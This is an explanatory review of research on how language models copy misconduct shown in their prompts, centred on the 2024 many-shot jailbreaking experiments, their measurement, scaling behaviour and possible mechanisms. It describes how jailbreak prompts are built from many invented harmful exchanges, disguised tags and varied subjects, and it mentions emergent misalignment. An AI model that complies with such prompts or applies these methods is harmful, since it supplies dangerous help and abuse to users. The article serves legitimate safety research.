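# How language models copy bad conduct shown in their prompts, and what many-shot jailbreaking shows

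## How examples in a prompt change a model's behaviour

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text that a user or developer gives it is called the prompt. A prompt can include examples, such as a few questions with their answers, before the question the user wants answered. Models tend to follow the pattern of these examples, which is a large part of what makes them useful. This tendency also raises the safety question of whether a model behaves worse after reading examples in which an assistant insults people or helps with crimes.

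In many experiments, models behave worse when their prompts contain examples of bad conduct. How much worse depends on the model, the number of examples, and whether the prompt presents them as conduct to continue or as material to consult.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout, so only the text in front of the model can change its behaviour from one prompt to the next. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, and a longer window has room for more examples. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*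 (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over 2023.

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives a base model, which can only continue text. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model may well follow a question with more questions, and that it reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxic language. Post-training then turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, then adjust it using people's preferences between responses.

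Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but the strength of this tendency varies a great deal between released models. In tests reported in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model, complied with about 70 percent of clearly harmful requests.

A model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with role tags marking who supplied each part. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes what post-training teaches the model about each role. System text, from the developer, carries authority. User text may contain anything, including typos, rudeness and harmful requests. Assistant text usually shows the model following instructions within its safety limits. A prompt full of invented assistant turns that break those limits is therefore unlike most of the model's post-training data.

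The tags are also a weaker signal than they look. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that text in an assistant's style, placed inside tool-output tags, still registered as 85 to 98 percent "assistant" in the models' internal representations.

### Learning a rule from the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the term in-context learning for learning a task from the prompt without changing the model's weights. It compares prompts with no examples of the task (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and typically 10 to 100 examples (few-shot). An example is also called a demonstration or a shot.

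In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave base models about a dozen short, harmless sentences, each followed by a made-up label. A complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter had the label "bar", and a description of a lovely evening with old friends had the label "foo". When the models were then given a new sentence about a place the writer would not go back to, they answered "bar". Nothing in pre-training links "bar" to bad experiences, so the models must have learned that link from the prompt.

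Gao and Gao traced this process in three models of three to four billion weights to attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the middle layers copy the type of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, to the position of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in the upper layers match it to labels with the same stored type and copy those labels into the answer. To check that the examples drive the result, Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the opposite type and left its label unchanged. On prompts with six examples, this cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 18. Using a replacement of the same type and length made almost no difference. The study covers only one-word labels, and it is an open question whether the same components are involved when a model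 copies a long harmful answer.

Examples can also override what a model already knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with the labels reversed, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but large ones followed it. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent. Instruction tuning weakened this effect. The accuracy of Google's PaLM base models fell to as low as 31 percent, well below chance, while their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance.

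Examples can mislead small models too. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small base models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on items that belonged under the other label. Accuracy was 12 percent or less, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the examples had balanced labels. In one of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, before the upper layers replaced it with the label from the examples. Repeating a word is easier than following a reversed rule, which may be why small models copy the label but fail to follow reversed rules.

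### Two ways to measure misconduct

The simpler measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the model gives the harmful response. It depends on how a study decides what counts as harmful. Some studies search the reply for stock phrases of refusal, others use a second model as judge, and the methods can disagree widely. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) used both a basic programmed check and a GPT-4 judge to test whether attacks had diverted a model from its task. The two methods disagreed on about 39 percent of the roughly 33,700 outputs, and the text being judged occasionally jailbroke the GPT-4 judge too.

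The other measure skips the judging of outputs. A researcher picks a particular harmful response in advance and computes the probability that the model gives to it. The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

NLL = −ln P(response | prompt)

The negative log-likelihood of a response is lower when the response is more likely. It is 4.6 for a response with probability 0.01 and 0.69 for one with probability 0.5. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative log-likelihood is the sum of theirs, and long responses have high values even when each token is quite likely. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a negative log-likelihood of about 10.5. Some studies therefore report the average per token.

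Anil and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response to study trends because it detects changes in an attack's effect even when success is very rare. Suppose that a few examples raise the probability of a harmful response from 0.0001 to 0.001. A researcher who tries 100 requests once each has a 99 percent chance of seeing no harmful response without the examples and a 90 percent chance with them, so the measured attack success rate will most likely be zero both times. The negative log-likelihood falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which reflects the tenfold increase in probability.

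This measure is limited too, because it tracks one wording and a model can misbehave in many others. A fall may partly reflect the model picking up the style and length of the examples. A response that has become ten times as likely may still be too rare to matter in practice. The two measures work best together, one to show the trend and the other to show whether the model produces anything harmful.

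### Obeying, copying and training

A model may misbehave because the prompt tells it to, because the prompt gives no such instruction but shows an assistant misbehaving, or because it learned to misbehave in training. All three causes can produce the same harmful reply, but they call for different remedies.

Training is the easiest to distinguish from examples in a prompt, because it changes the model's weights. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues further trained safety-tuned models on answers that contained insecure code. The models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions too. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment. The fault persists in every later conversation with the retrained model, whereas the effect of examples in a prompt ends when the prompt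 is removed.

Obeying an instruction and copying examples are hard to separate, because a series of questions and answers that ends with an unanswered question is itself a kind of request to continue in the same way. Rao and colleagues listed them as different kinds of attack. A direct instruction tells the model to drop its task, while "few-shot hacking" gives it misleading examples, such as sentences with the wrong sentiment labels, and leaves it to infer what to do.

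Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how much depends on that implied request. They took eight pieces of reckless advice on money or extreme sports and put them into prompts either as an assistant's earlier replies or as documents to consult. They then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, 35 of which had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1 percent when the advice appeared as documents, and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as replies. For financial advice, the gap was nearly as large on the 35 unrelated questions, with rates of 1.1 percent for documents and 28.6 percent for replies.

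An explicit instruction to continue the style and attitude of the text raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 68 percent when the documents were harmful, but produced none when they were harmless. So this model often gave misaligned answers only when it had both harmful text and an instruction to continue it. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following would predict much of this pattern, so the result does not show that the model copies without in some sense obeying. Among other models, xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none.

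### Toxic continuations and the first few-shot attacks

Before chat assistants were common, researchers had already measured how much language models copy bad language. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split 100,000 web sentences in half and had five language models continue the first halves. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. The chance that GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries was 0.87 after a toxic opening and 0.50 after a non-toxic one.

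In the original sentences, by contrast, the second half was very slightly less toxic when the first half was toxic. Gehman and colleagues had deliberately oversampled toxic sentences, which affects how the two halves relate, so this comparison doesn't establish that the models exaggerate a link that human writing lacks. A safer conclusion is that of *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that ran a similar test and found that the toxicity of the model's text closely followed that of the prompt. These systems had no safety training to overcome, and the high figure for non-toxic openings shows that they produced a lot of toxicity even without an example to copy.

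By 2023, researchers were testing whether examples in a prompt could make instruction-tuned models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and colleagues placed harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request, which could be on a different subject. They tested four models on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. A phrase search and a judging model scored the replies, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. The attack success rates are below, with a dash for prompts they did not complete because of the limited context window.

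| Examples in the prompt | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

For GPT-4, the first five examples seem to have almost no effect, and the next five raise the success rate to nearly half. The success rate doesn't show whether the first five had no effect on the model or raised a tiny probability to one that was still small.

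Wei and colleagues offered a simple mathematical account that favours the second possibility. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful text source, with a small weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Each harmful example is more likely to have come from the harmful source, so each one multiplies the odds of that source. If λ is 0.001 and every example doubles the odds, ten examples raise them from about one in a thousand to roughly even. The rate of harmful answers therefore stays near zero at first and then climbs quickly. By the same reasoning, examples of refusal should push the model towards safety, and Wei and colleagues tried them as a defence.

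The account makes the strong assumption that neither source changes with what comes before it in the prompt. If so, the examples can only select between two kinds of behaviour that the model already has, and the model cannot learn anything new from them. One of the main disputes about why copying happens is whether this describes real models fairly.

The three open models had context windows of only 4,096 tokens, so their trials stopped at 10 or 15 examples, while the success rates were still rising. In 2024, Anil and colleagues tried the attack on models whose context windows could hold hundreds of examples, and found that it kept getting more effective as the number of examples grew.

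## The many-shot jailbreaking experiments of 2024

A jailbreak gets a model to do something that its safety training taught it to refuse. Anil and colleagues used the name many-shot jailbreaking for prompts that contain many invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they ran most of their tests on the company's Claude 2.0 model. They measured copying across a much wider range in the number of examples than earlier few-shot studies had, and any explanation of why models copy bad conduct has to fit their results.

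Anil and colleagues told other AI developers about the work in confidence before announcing it in April 2024. They published partly because the attack is so simple that they expected others to discover it soon. They also thought that models could not yet do catastrophic harm, so it was a good time to look for remedies.

### How the experiments worked

Each prompt contained a made-up conversation in which a user made one request after another and the assistant behaved badly every time, for instance by helping with a crime. The conversation ended with a new request, and the model under attack wrote the reply.

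Writing hundreds of harmful exchanges by hand would be slow, so Anil and colleagues generated them with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the exchanges and varied how many went into the prompt, up to 256. To measure success rates, they made the shorter prompts by trimming longer ones and kept the final request the same, so a higher success rate with more examples can't be due to easier requests.

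The refusal classifier for the harmful requests was Claude 2.0 itself, with about a dozen labelled examples in its prompt. It sorted replies into those that refused or pushed back and those that were potentially harmful, and it agreed with human labels on about 98 percent of 2,000 replies.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and showed how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. A keyword search counted 96.0 percent of attacks in languages with little training data as successful, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions counted only 2.7 percent. The classifier that Anil and colleagues used is less open to this problem because they checked it against human judgement, but it did not measure whether a reply would have been any use to a criminal.

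They also computed the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers chosen in advance, averaged over many prompts:

NLL(n) = average of −ln P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)

Here q₁ to qₙ are the questions in the n examples, a₁ to aₙ are the assistant's answers to them, q* is the final request and a* is the harmful answer to it. In most of the experiments, the final question and answer came from the same collection as the examples.

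For harmful requests, this average was in the hundreds at every prompt length because the answers were long. Even so, Claude 2.0 gave some kind of harmful answer to well over half of the requests in some categories. As the number of examples grew, the average fell along a regular curve known as a power law, as it also does when models learn harmless tasks from examples.

### Requests for harmful help

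Anil and colleagues based their harmful requests on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which list what customers may not do with their models. The helpful-only model wrote about 2,500 questions in each of four categories. The researchers read 200 from each category to confirm that a direct answer would be harmful. The table shows the percentage of replies from Claude 2.0 that the classifier counted as harmful.

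| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

With eight examples or fewer, the attack almost never worked. At 32 examples it had some success in every category, and at 205 it succeeded on 39 to 73 percent of requests, depending on the category. In their summary, Anil and colleagues say the attack does not work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" is too strong for harmful requests, since even with 205 examples Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answer to about six in ten of those about violence and hate.

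The rate of harmful replies did not level off in the experiments, even with prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. The trend is less certain for discrimination, where the rate rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 examples. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, so each appears to be based on 256 replies, and chance alone could move a rate near 50 percent by about six points in either direction. Chance may therefore explain the rise for discrimination, but the rises in the other three categories are larger than it would normally produce.

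A 70,000-token prompt with 200 to 250 exchanges has roughly 300 tokens for each. At that length, a context window of 4,096 tokens, which limited Wei and colleagues' tests on open models, would hold about a dozen exchanges. With so few examples, the attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded less than 6 percent of the time, so for this model and these requests it became a serious problem only with longer windows.

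Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had reached 81 percent on GPT-4 with only a few examples. They used different requests and judged replies differently, which may explain part of the gap. Claude 2.0 was also unusually resistant to other jailbreaks, so the number of examples needed to overcome its training is probably not typical of models from that time.

### Questions about malevolent traits

Another group of tests used yes/no questions about the model's own character. Perez and colleagues had published these questions in 2022 to detect traits such as psychopathy. In the examples, an assistant answered as a psychopath would. The final question was a new one about the same trait.

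Anil and colleagues ran this test on five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. With about 128 examples, all five gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time. Claude 2.0 also came close to 100 percent on four other traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism, a desire to acquire resources, and the belief that the ends justify the means. The researchers left out Google DeepMind's models because those models did not provide the token probabilities they needed.

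Models from four developers behaved alike, so a peculiarity of Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the cause. But these questions are a much milder test than requests for help with a crime. A model that chose between "yes" and "no" at random would give the malevolent answer half the time, and neither answer contains dangerous information. The test also doesn't show whether a model that answers "yes" to a question about manipulating people would manipulate anyone if it had the chance.

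### Harmless questions answered with insults

The remaining tests used harmless questions. Anil and colleagues took 568 questions that people had written while helping to train a model, such as whether it knew anything about Cantonese opera. The helpful-only model wrote abusive answers to use as examples. To score the replies to new questions, the researchers asked Claude 2.0 whether each reply contained anything rude, mean or irreverent.

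Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples, and more than 90 percent of the time after 256. With 8 examples, it gave harmful help on at most 1.2 percent of requests. The statement that the attack fails with 5 examples is therefore much more accurate for harmful requests than for insults. Some of the difference may be because even a merely irreverent reply counted as an insult.

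These questions gave the model no reason to refuse. A polite answer about opera would have broken no rule and pleased the user. The examples instead led the model to produce abuse that nobody had requested, so they must have done more than weaken its refusals. An explanation that covers only why models stop refusing would not account for this result.

### Examples on a different subject

In the tests above, the examples and the final request were of the same kind. Someone who wants dangerous knowledge may be unable to write such examples, because they would already need that knowledge. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on one subject could produce harmful answers on another.

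One experiment used requests about deception as the target and compared three kinds of prompt. The first had examples about deception. The second had only examples about discrimination, and the attack failed. The third had examples from every category except deception, and it worked as well as the first. On this target, then, varied examples made up for the lack of any about deception.

A natural reading is that the model infers a rule from the examples, and that the range of examples determines how broad the rule is. If every example expresses a prejudice, the rule could be that this assistant says prejudiced things, which would not apply to a request to plan a fraud. If the examples cover violence, drugs and prejudice, a rule that fits them all is that this assistant will answer anything.

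The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Wei and colleagues' mathematical account. On that account, every harmful example, whatever its subject, raises the odds that the text comes from a single harmful source, so examples about discrimination should have worked on deception too. The account could still hold if it assumed several harmful sources that cover different subjects. The result also suggests that filling a prompt with harmful text does not by itself make a model comply with every harmful request.

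Deception was a favourable case. With most other categories as the target, varied examples from the remaining categories worked less well than matched ones, although adding more of them still steadily raised the success rate. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could become a "universal" jailbreak, but they did not demonstrate this.

The other reason is that the evidence that narrow examples fail comes from only one pairing, discrimination examples with a deception target. In the sample answers that Anil and colleagues print, the discrimination answer argues for an opinion, while the deception answer is a numbered plan. The discrimination examples may have failed because they had the wrong form rather than because they were too alike. Testing several narrow sets of examples on each target would help separate these possibilities.

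### Different labels for the speakers

A prompt with hundreds of role tags looks suspicious, and a developer could screen for it. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether the attack depends on the usual tags by changing them in the prompts that elicit insults. The changes did not weaken the attack and seem to have made it somewhat stronger. The researchers suggest that this is because a conversation in an unfamiliar format is less like the ones in the model's safety training.

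They also studied how a model handles unfamiliar labels internally. They recorded its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, at the user and assistant tags in 1,000 ordinary conversations. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction that separates the two roles. They then replaced the tags in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant.

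Over the first few exchanges, the activations at "banana" came to resemble those at a user tag, and the activations at "orange" those at an assistant tag. This happened even when the conversation opened with the assistant's turn. In Anil and colleagues' example of this, the model reversed the two roles at first, then got them right as the conversation went on.

So the model can infer who is speaking from the content of a conversation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* similarly found that text in an assistant's style can register as the assistant's, whatever its tags. But the conversations with replaced labels were ordinary ones, so they show how an attack with unusual labels could work without establishing that such attacks do work this way.

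### A second test on HarmBench

The same researchers designed the requests, prompts and classifier behind the success rates above, so they also used a public benchmark, *HarmBench*, as an outside standard. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created it because studies of jailbreaks used such different methods that nobody could compare their results. They showed, for example, that the length of the replies a study generates can change the attack success rate by up to 30 percent. They compared 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences.

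HarmBench counts a reply as harmful if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to. Faulty malware therefore still counts as a successful attack. This standard is meant to measure a model's willingness to do harm separately from its competence.

A separate part of the team that wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking* ran the attack on Claude 2.0, using its own code and the 200 standard text requests in HarmBench. Anil and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 31 percent of the time with 128 examples. When Mazeika and colleagues tested the same model on the standard requests, asking directly never worked, and their best attack method, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded about 2 percent of the time.

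The two figures come from different judges. Anil and colleagues used GPT-4, while Mazeika and colleagues used the HarmBench judge, a smaller model they had trained for the purpose. The two judges agreed on 91 percent of 200,000 sample replies. In 77 percent of the disagreements, the HarmBench judge labeled the reply harmful and GPT-4 did not. Because GPT-4 labeled fewer replies harmful, the change of judge is unlikely to have exaggerated the advantage of many-shot jailbreaking.

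In the HarmBench tests, examples from the same category as the final request made the attack more effective, mainly when there were few examples, but the attack also worked without any from that category. It succeeded least often in the categories with the fewest requests in HarmBench. The examples also came from HarmBench, so these categories were the rarest in the prompts too. Anil and colleagues warn against concluding from the low rates that Claude 2.0 was safer on those subjects.

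This replication makes it less likely that the main result depends on a particular set of requests, a particular judge or an error in the code, although the same team ran it on the same model. The rate of 31 percent is near the bottom of the 29 to 64 percent range that the main experiments found with 128 examples. Anil and colleagues also found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with other kinds of jailbreak can make it more effective.

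### How far the results reach

All five models date from 2023. Anil and colleagues compared models from different developers only on the yes/no questions, so the evidence on harmful requests, insults and changes of subject comes from Claude models. By the time they announced the results, Anthropic had already added some defences to its systems, so the published rates may not apply even to the Claude service available in April 2024.

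*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tested models of various sizes with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, nearly twice the length that Anthropic's team had used. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that many-shot attacks still succeeded on both open and commercial models, and that a new defence substantially reduced their success rate.

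The basic form of the attack also required a way to insert a false conversation history into the prompt. Developers could do this with Claude 2.0 through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another, but users of the chat services ChatGPT and Claude.ai could not. The measured rates therefore apply to people with API access and are weaker evidence of what an ordinary chat user could do.

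A persistent attacker could probably succeed with many-shot prompts more often than the reported rates suggest, because they can repeat failed attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition with undisguised harmful requests, drawing 100 replies to each from open models. The success rate was 50 percent, as judged by a language model.

Outsiders cannot rerun the original experiments exactly, because Anil and colleagues kept their code and data private. They also gave no error bars, arguing that consistent trends across many datasets matter more than a precise figure for one. That argument is reasonable for their main finding, since the rise with more examples appears in every group of tests and is far too large to be chance. It is weaker for the experiment on changes of subject, which depends on comparing a few curves for a single target.

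## The view that bad conduct is learned like any other task

One explanation for these results is that a language model learns bad conduct from a prompt the same way it learns any other task. A model shown a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word, and one shown a few worked sums will add. On this view, a prompt full of insults makes a model insult people through the same process. Anil and colleagues proposed this hypothesis and ran several experiments relevant to it.

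There are good reasons to think that models learn bad conduct like any other task. During pre-training, a model predicts text better if it uses any pattern in the text so far, pleasant or not. For example, the next line of a quarrel is easier to predict from how rude the speakers have been. A general process for continuing patterns would therefore cover bad conduct too, so no separate process would be needed. It would also explain why Claude 2.0 insulted people who had asked harmless questions, since the examples in the prompt gave it a pattern to continue.

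Experiments can test this view. If it is right, harmful answers should become more likely as examples accumulate, following the same kind of curve as correct answers to harmless questions. Models that learn harmless tasks quickly from a prompt should also copy bad conduct quickly. Changing the prompt's layout shouldn't slow the learning much if the pattern remains.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that one formula described the effect of adding examples on all their tasks:

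NLL(n) = C n^(−a) + K

As before, n is the number of examples and NLL(n) is the average negative log-likelihood. C, a and K are constants fitted to the measurements.

K is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. If K is above zero, no prompt of any length can make the answer certain. But a high K doesn't always mean a model is safe, because the measure tracks only one wording of each answer.

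C is the height of the curve above K when the prompt has one example, and it sets the intercept. A model that is very unlikely to misbehave after one example has a high intercept. The formula gives infinity for zero examples, so Anil and colleagues also tried a modified version that stays finite there. The modified version fitted the results on psychopathy questions well, even with few examples.

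The exponent a determines how fast the curve falls. Doubling the number of examples divides the curve's height above K by 2^a, which is about 1.4 if a is 0.5 and 2 if a is 1. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes and a is its steepness, so researchers also call the exponent the slope.

An invented case shows how the formula works. Suppose that K is 0, C is 8 and a is 0.5.

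| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

The negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply halves every time the number of examples quadruples. The probability of such a reply stays close to zero at first and then rises steeply, much as the rate of harmful replies from Claude 2.0 did. A model's safety training can therefore seem to fail suddenly even though the underlying change has been steady from the first example.

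To find how many examples bring the negative log-likelihood down to a target t, rearrange the formula with K = 0:

n = (C / t)^(1/a)

For a target of 0.5, this gives 16², or 256 examples. If a developer doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 32², or 1,024. If the developer instead leaves C at 8 and halves a to 0.25, the attacker needs 16⁴, or 65,536. At 300 tokens per example, roughly the length in the longest prompts that Anthropic's team used, 1,024 examples take up about 300,000 tokens and 65,536 take up nearly 20 million. Only the first prompt would fit into the 10-million-token context windows that existed by 2024.

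The exponent, a, matters more than the intercept because halving a squares the number of examples an attacker needs, while doubling C, which raises the intercept, only multiplies that number by 2^(1/a). This multiplier is 4 when a is 0.5 and 1,024 when a is 0.1, so a higher intercept can still be a strong protection if the exponent is already small.

### Harmless tasks, larger models and new labels

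Anil and colleagues tested whether learning harmless tasks follows the same law, using six public sets of questions. The sets covered logic puzzles, trivia, common sense, ambiguous pronouns, claims about well-known things, and questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. On all six, the negative log-likelihood of the target answers fell along a power law as the number of examples grew.

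The view predicts this result, but the comparison is loose because the team ran the harmless tasks on the base model from which it had made Claude 2.0, and measured harmful answers on the finished assistant. The results therefore don't show that a single safety-trained model learns both kinds of task in the same way. The harmful requests can be compared more closely with each other, because the model and method were the same for all of them. The curves for violence, deception, discrimination and illegal goods had similar exponents despite their very different content.

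Anil and colleagues also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of misbehaving. This result is expected if the skill that makes a model good at following examples also makes it copy bad ones. It is worrying because developers want models with more of that skill.

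Larger models are better at learning some patterns from a prompt even when the patterns have no moral content. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models invented languages. Each language was a set of strings that followed an artificial grammar, and the models saw up to 1,024 of these strings. The test was whether a model gave new valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Larger models did better when the strings were in the prompt, but size made no difference when the models were trained further on the strings.

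Anil and colleagues also measured learning in an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, using two harmless sets of questions, one about misconceptions and one of school mathematics problems. A formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted both sets well, and larger models had lower curves throughout. That formula did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions. In this family, then, size affected the copying of a malevolent trait differently from the learning of two ordinary tasks. The answer format may explain the difference, since a yes/no answer is much shorter than a worked solution. Either way, larger models do not have larger exponents on every task.

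The third consequence is that a prompt's layout seems to affect where the model starts, but not how fast it learns from the examples. In prompts that elicit insults, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant tags, translated the tags into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the intercept substantially and left the slope almost the same. An attacker who had to avoid the usual tags could therefore still succeed with a long enough prompt.

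### Which parts of a model do the learning

Similar curves are indirect evidence, so researchers have also looked inside models for the components that learn from examples. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most of this learning comes from induction heads. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a story mentions "Zelda Quimby" and later says "Zelda", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Quimby" next.

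Two heads in different layers do this together. The first records at each token which token came before it, so the record at "Quimby" shows that it followed "Zelda". When the model reaches the second "Zelda", the other head uses that record to find "Quimby" and raises the probability that "Quimby" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

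Copying a style of conduct is very different from copying a name, but Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar heads also match things that are only roughly alike. In a many-shot prompt, the pattern could be that every question gets an abusive reply. Such a head would work the same way whether the replies were abusive or polite.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models over the course of training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced learning from the prompt. In large models, the evidence that the heads account for most of this learning was only correlational.

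Later work suggests that another kind of head matters more for learning a task from examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads whose output represents a whole task, such as naming a country's capital. In the model GPT-J, the most important of these heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Only some of these heads behaved like induction heads on repeated random text.

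Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and heads that represent the task, using 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. They disabled each kind in turn and gave the models ten examples of a task. Disabling the task heads clearly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided that the researchers left the most important task heads working.

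A year earlier, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) had instead concluded that induction heads are essential. In experiments on Llama-3-8B and other models, stopping these heads from attending to matching earlier tokens lowered performance on pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt argue that such studies attributed the effects of task heads to induction heads, because some heads are both. They also found that many task heads start out as induction heads during training and change later. The two accounts may therefore describe earlier and later stages of the same development.

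Whether the same attention heads handle harmful and harmless examples matters more for the copying of bad conduct than which kind of head is responsible. Yin and Steinhardt used ordinary language tasks, so their results don't answer this question. To test it directly, researchers could disable the heads that matter most for harmless tasks and check whether the model still copied insults. If it didn't, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared process than similar curves are.

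### How a simple mechanism can produce a power law

Anil and colleagues also analysed a simplified model to see whether a mechanism of this kind would produce a power law. The model's early layers condense each example into a set of numbers. A single attention head then averages these numbers over all the examples, and the remaining layers use the average and the final question to produce an answer.

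With only a few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the prompt. As the number grows, it settles towards a long-run value, and its squared distance from that value shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Errors in opposite directions cancel out over many prompts, but the effect of the squared error remains. The average probability of a harmful answer after n examples is then approximately

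P(n) ≈ P∞ + T/n

P∞ is the probability the model would reach with unlimited examples. T depends on how much the examples vary and how the later layers respond to the average. The formula is a power law with an exponent of exactly 1. As long as P∞ isn't zero, the negative log-likelihood approaches its limit at the same rate.

A different mechanism gives the same exponent. Attention heads usually give some of their attention to the marker that opens the text. As the prompt grows, the marker's share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the examples have more influence on the answer even if they don't give the model a more accurate idea of the task.

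The measured curves don't obviously fit an exponent of 1. For harmful requests, the average negative log-likelihood stayed roughly between 400 and 560 as the number of examples rose from 1 to 64. If K were zero, even a fall across that whole range would mean an exponent of only about 0.08. An exponent of 1 could produce such a small fall only if K were large, and then seven-eighths of the total fall would come by the eighth example. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work.

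### How much the matching curves prove

The two simplified mechanisms produce the same power-law curve, although one improves the model's estimate of the task and the other dilutes a marker, so the cause can't be identified from the curve alone. Power laws are also common in language models. Anil and colleagues cite earlier work which found that prediction errors on ordinary text fall along a power law as the text gets longer. Two processes could both follow a power law without sharing any components.

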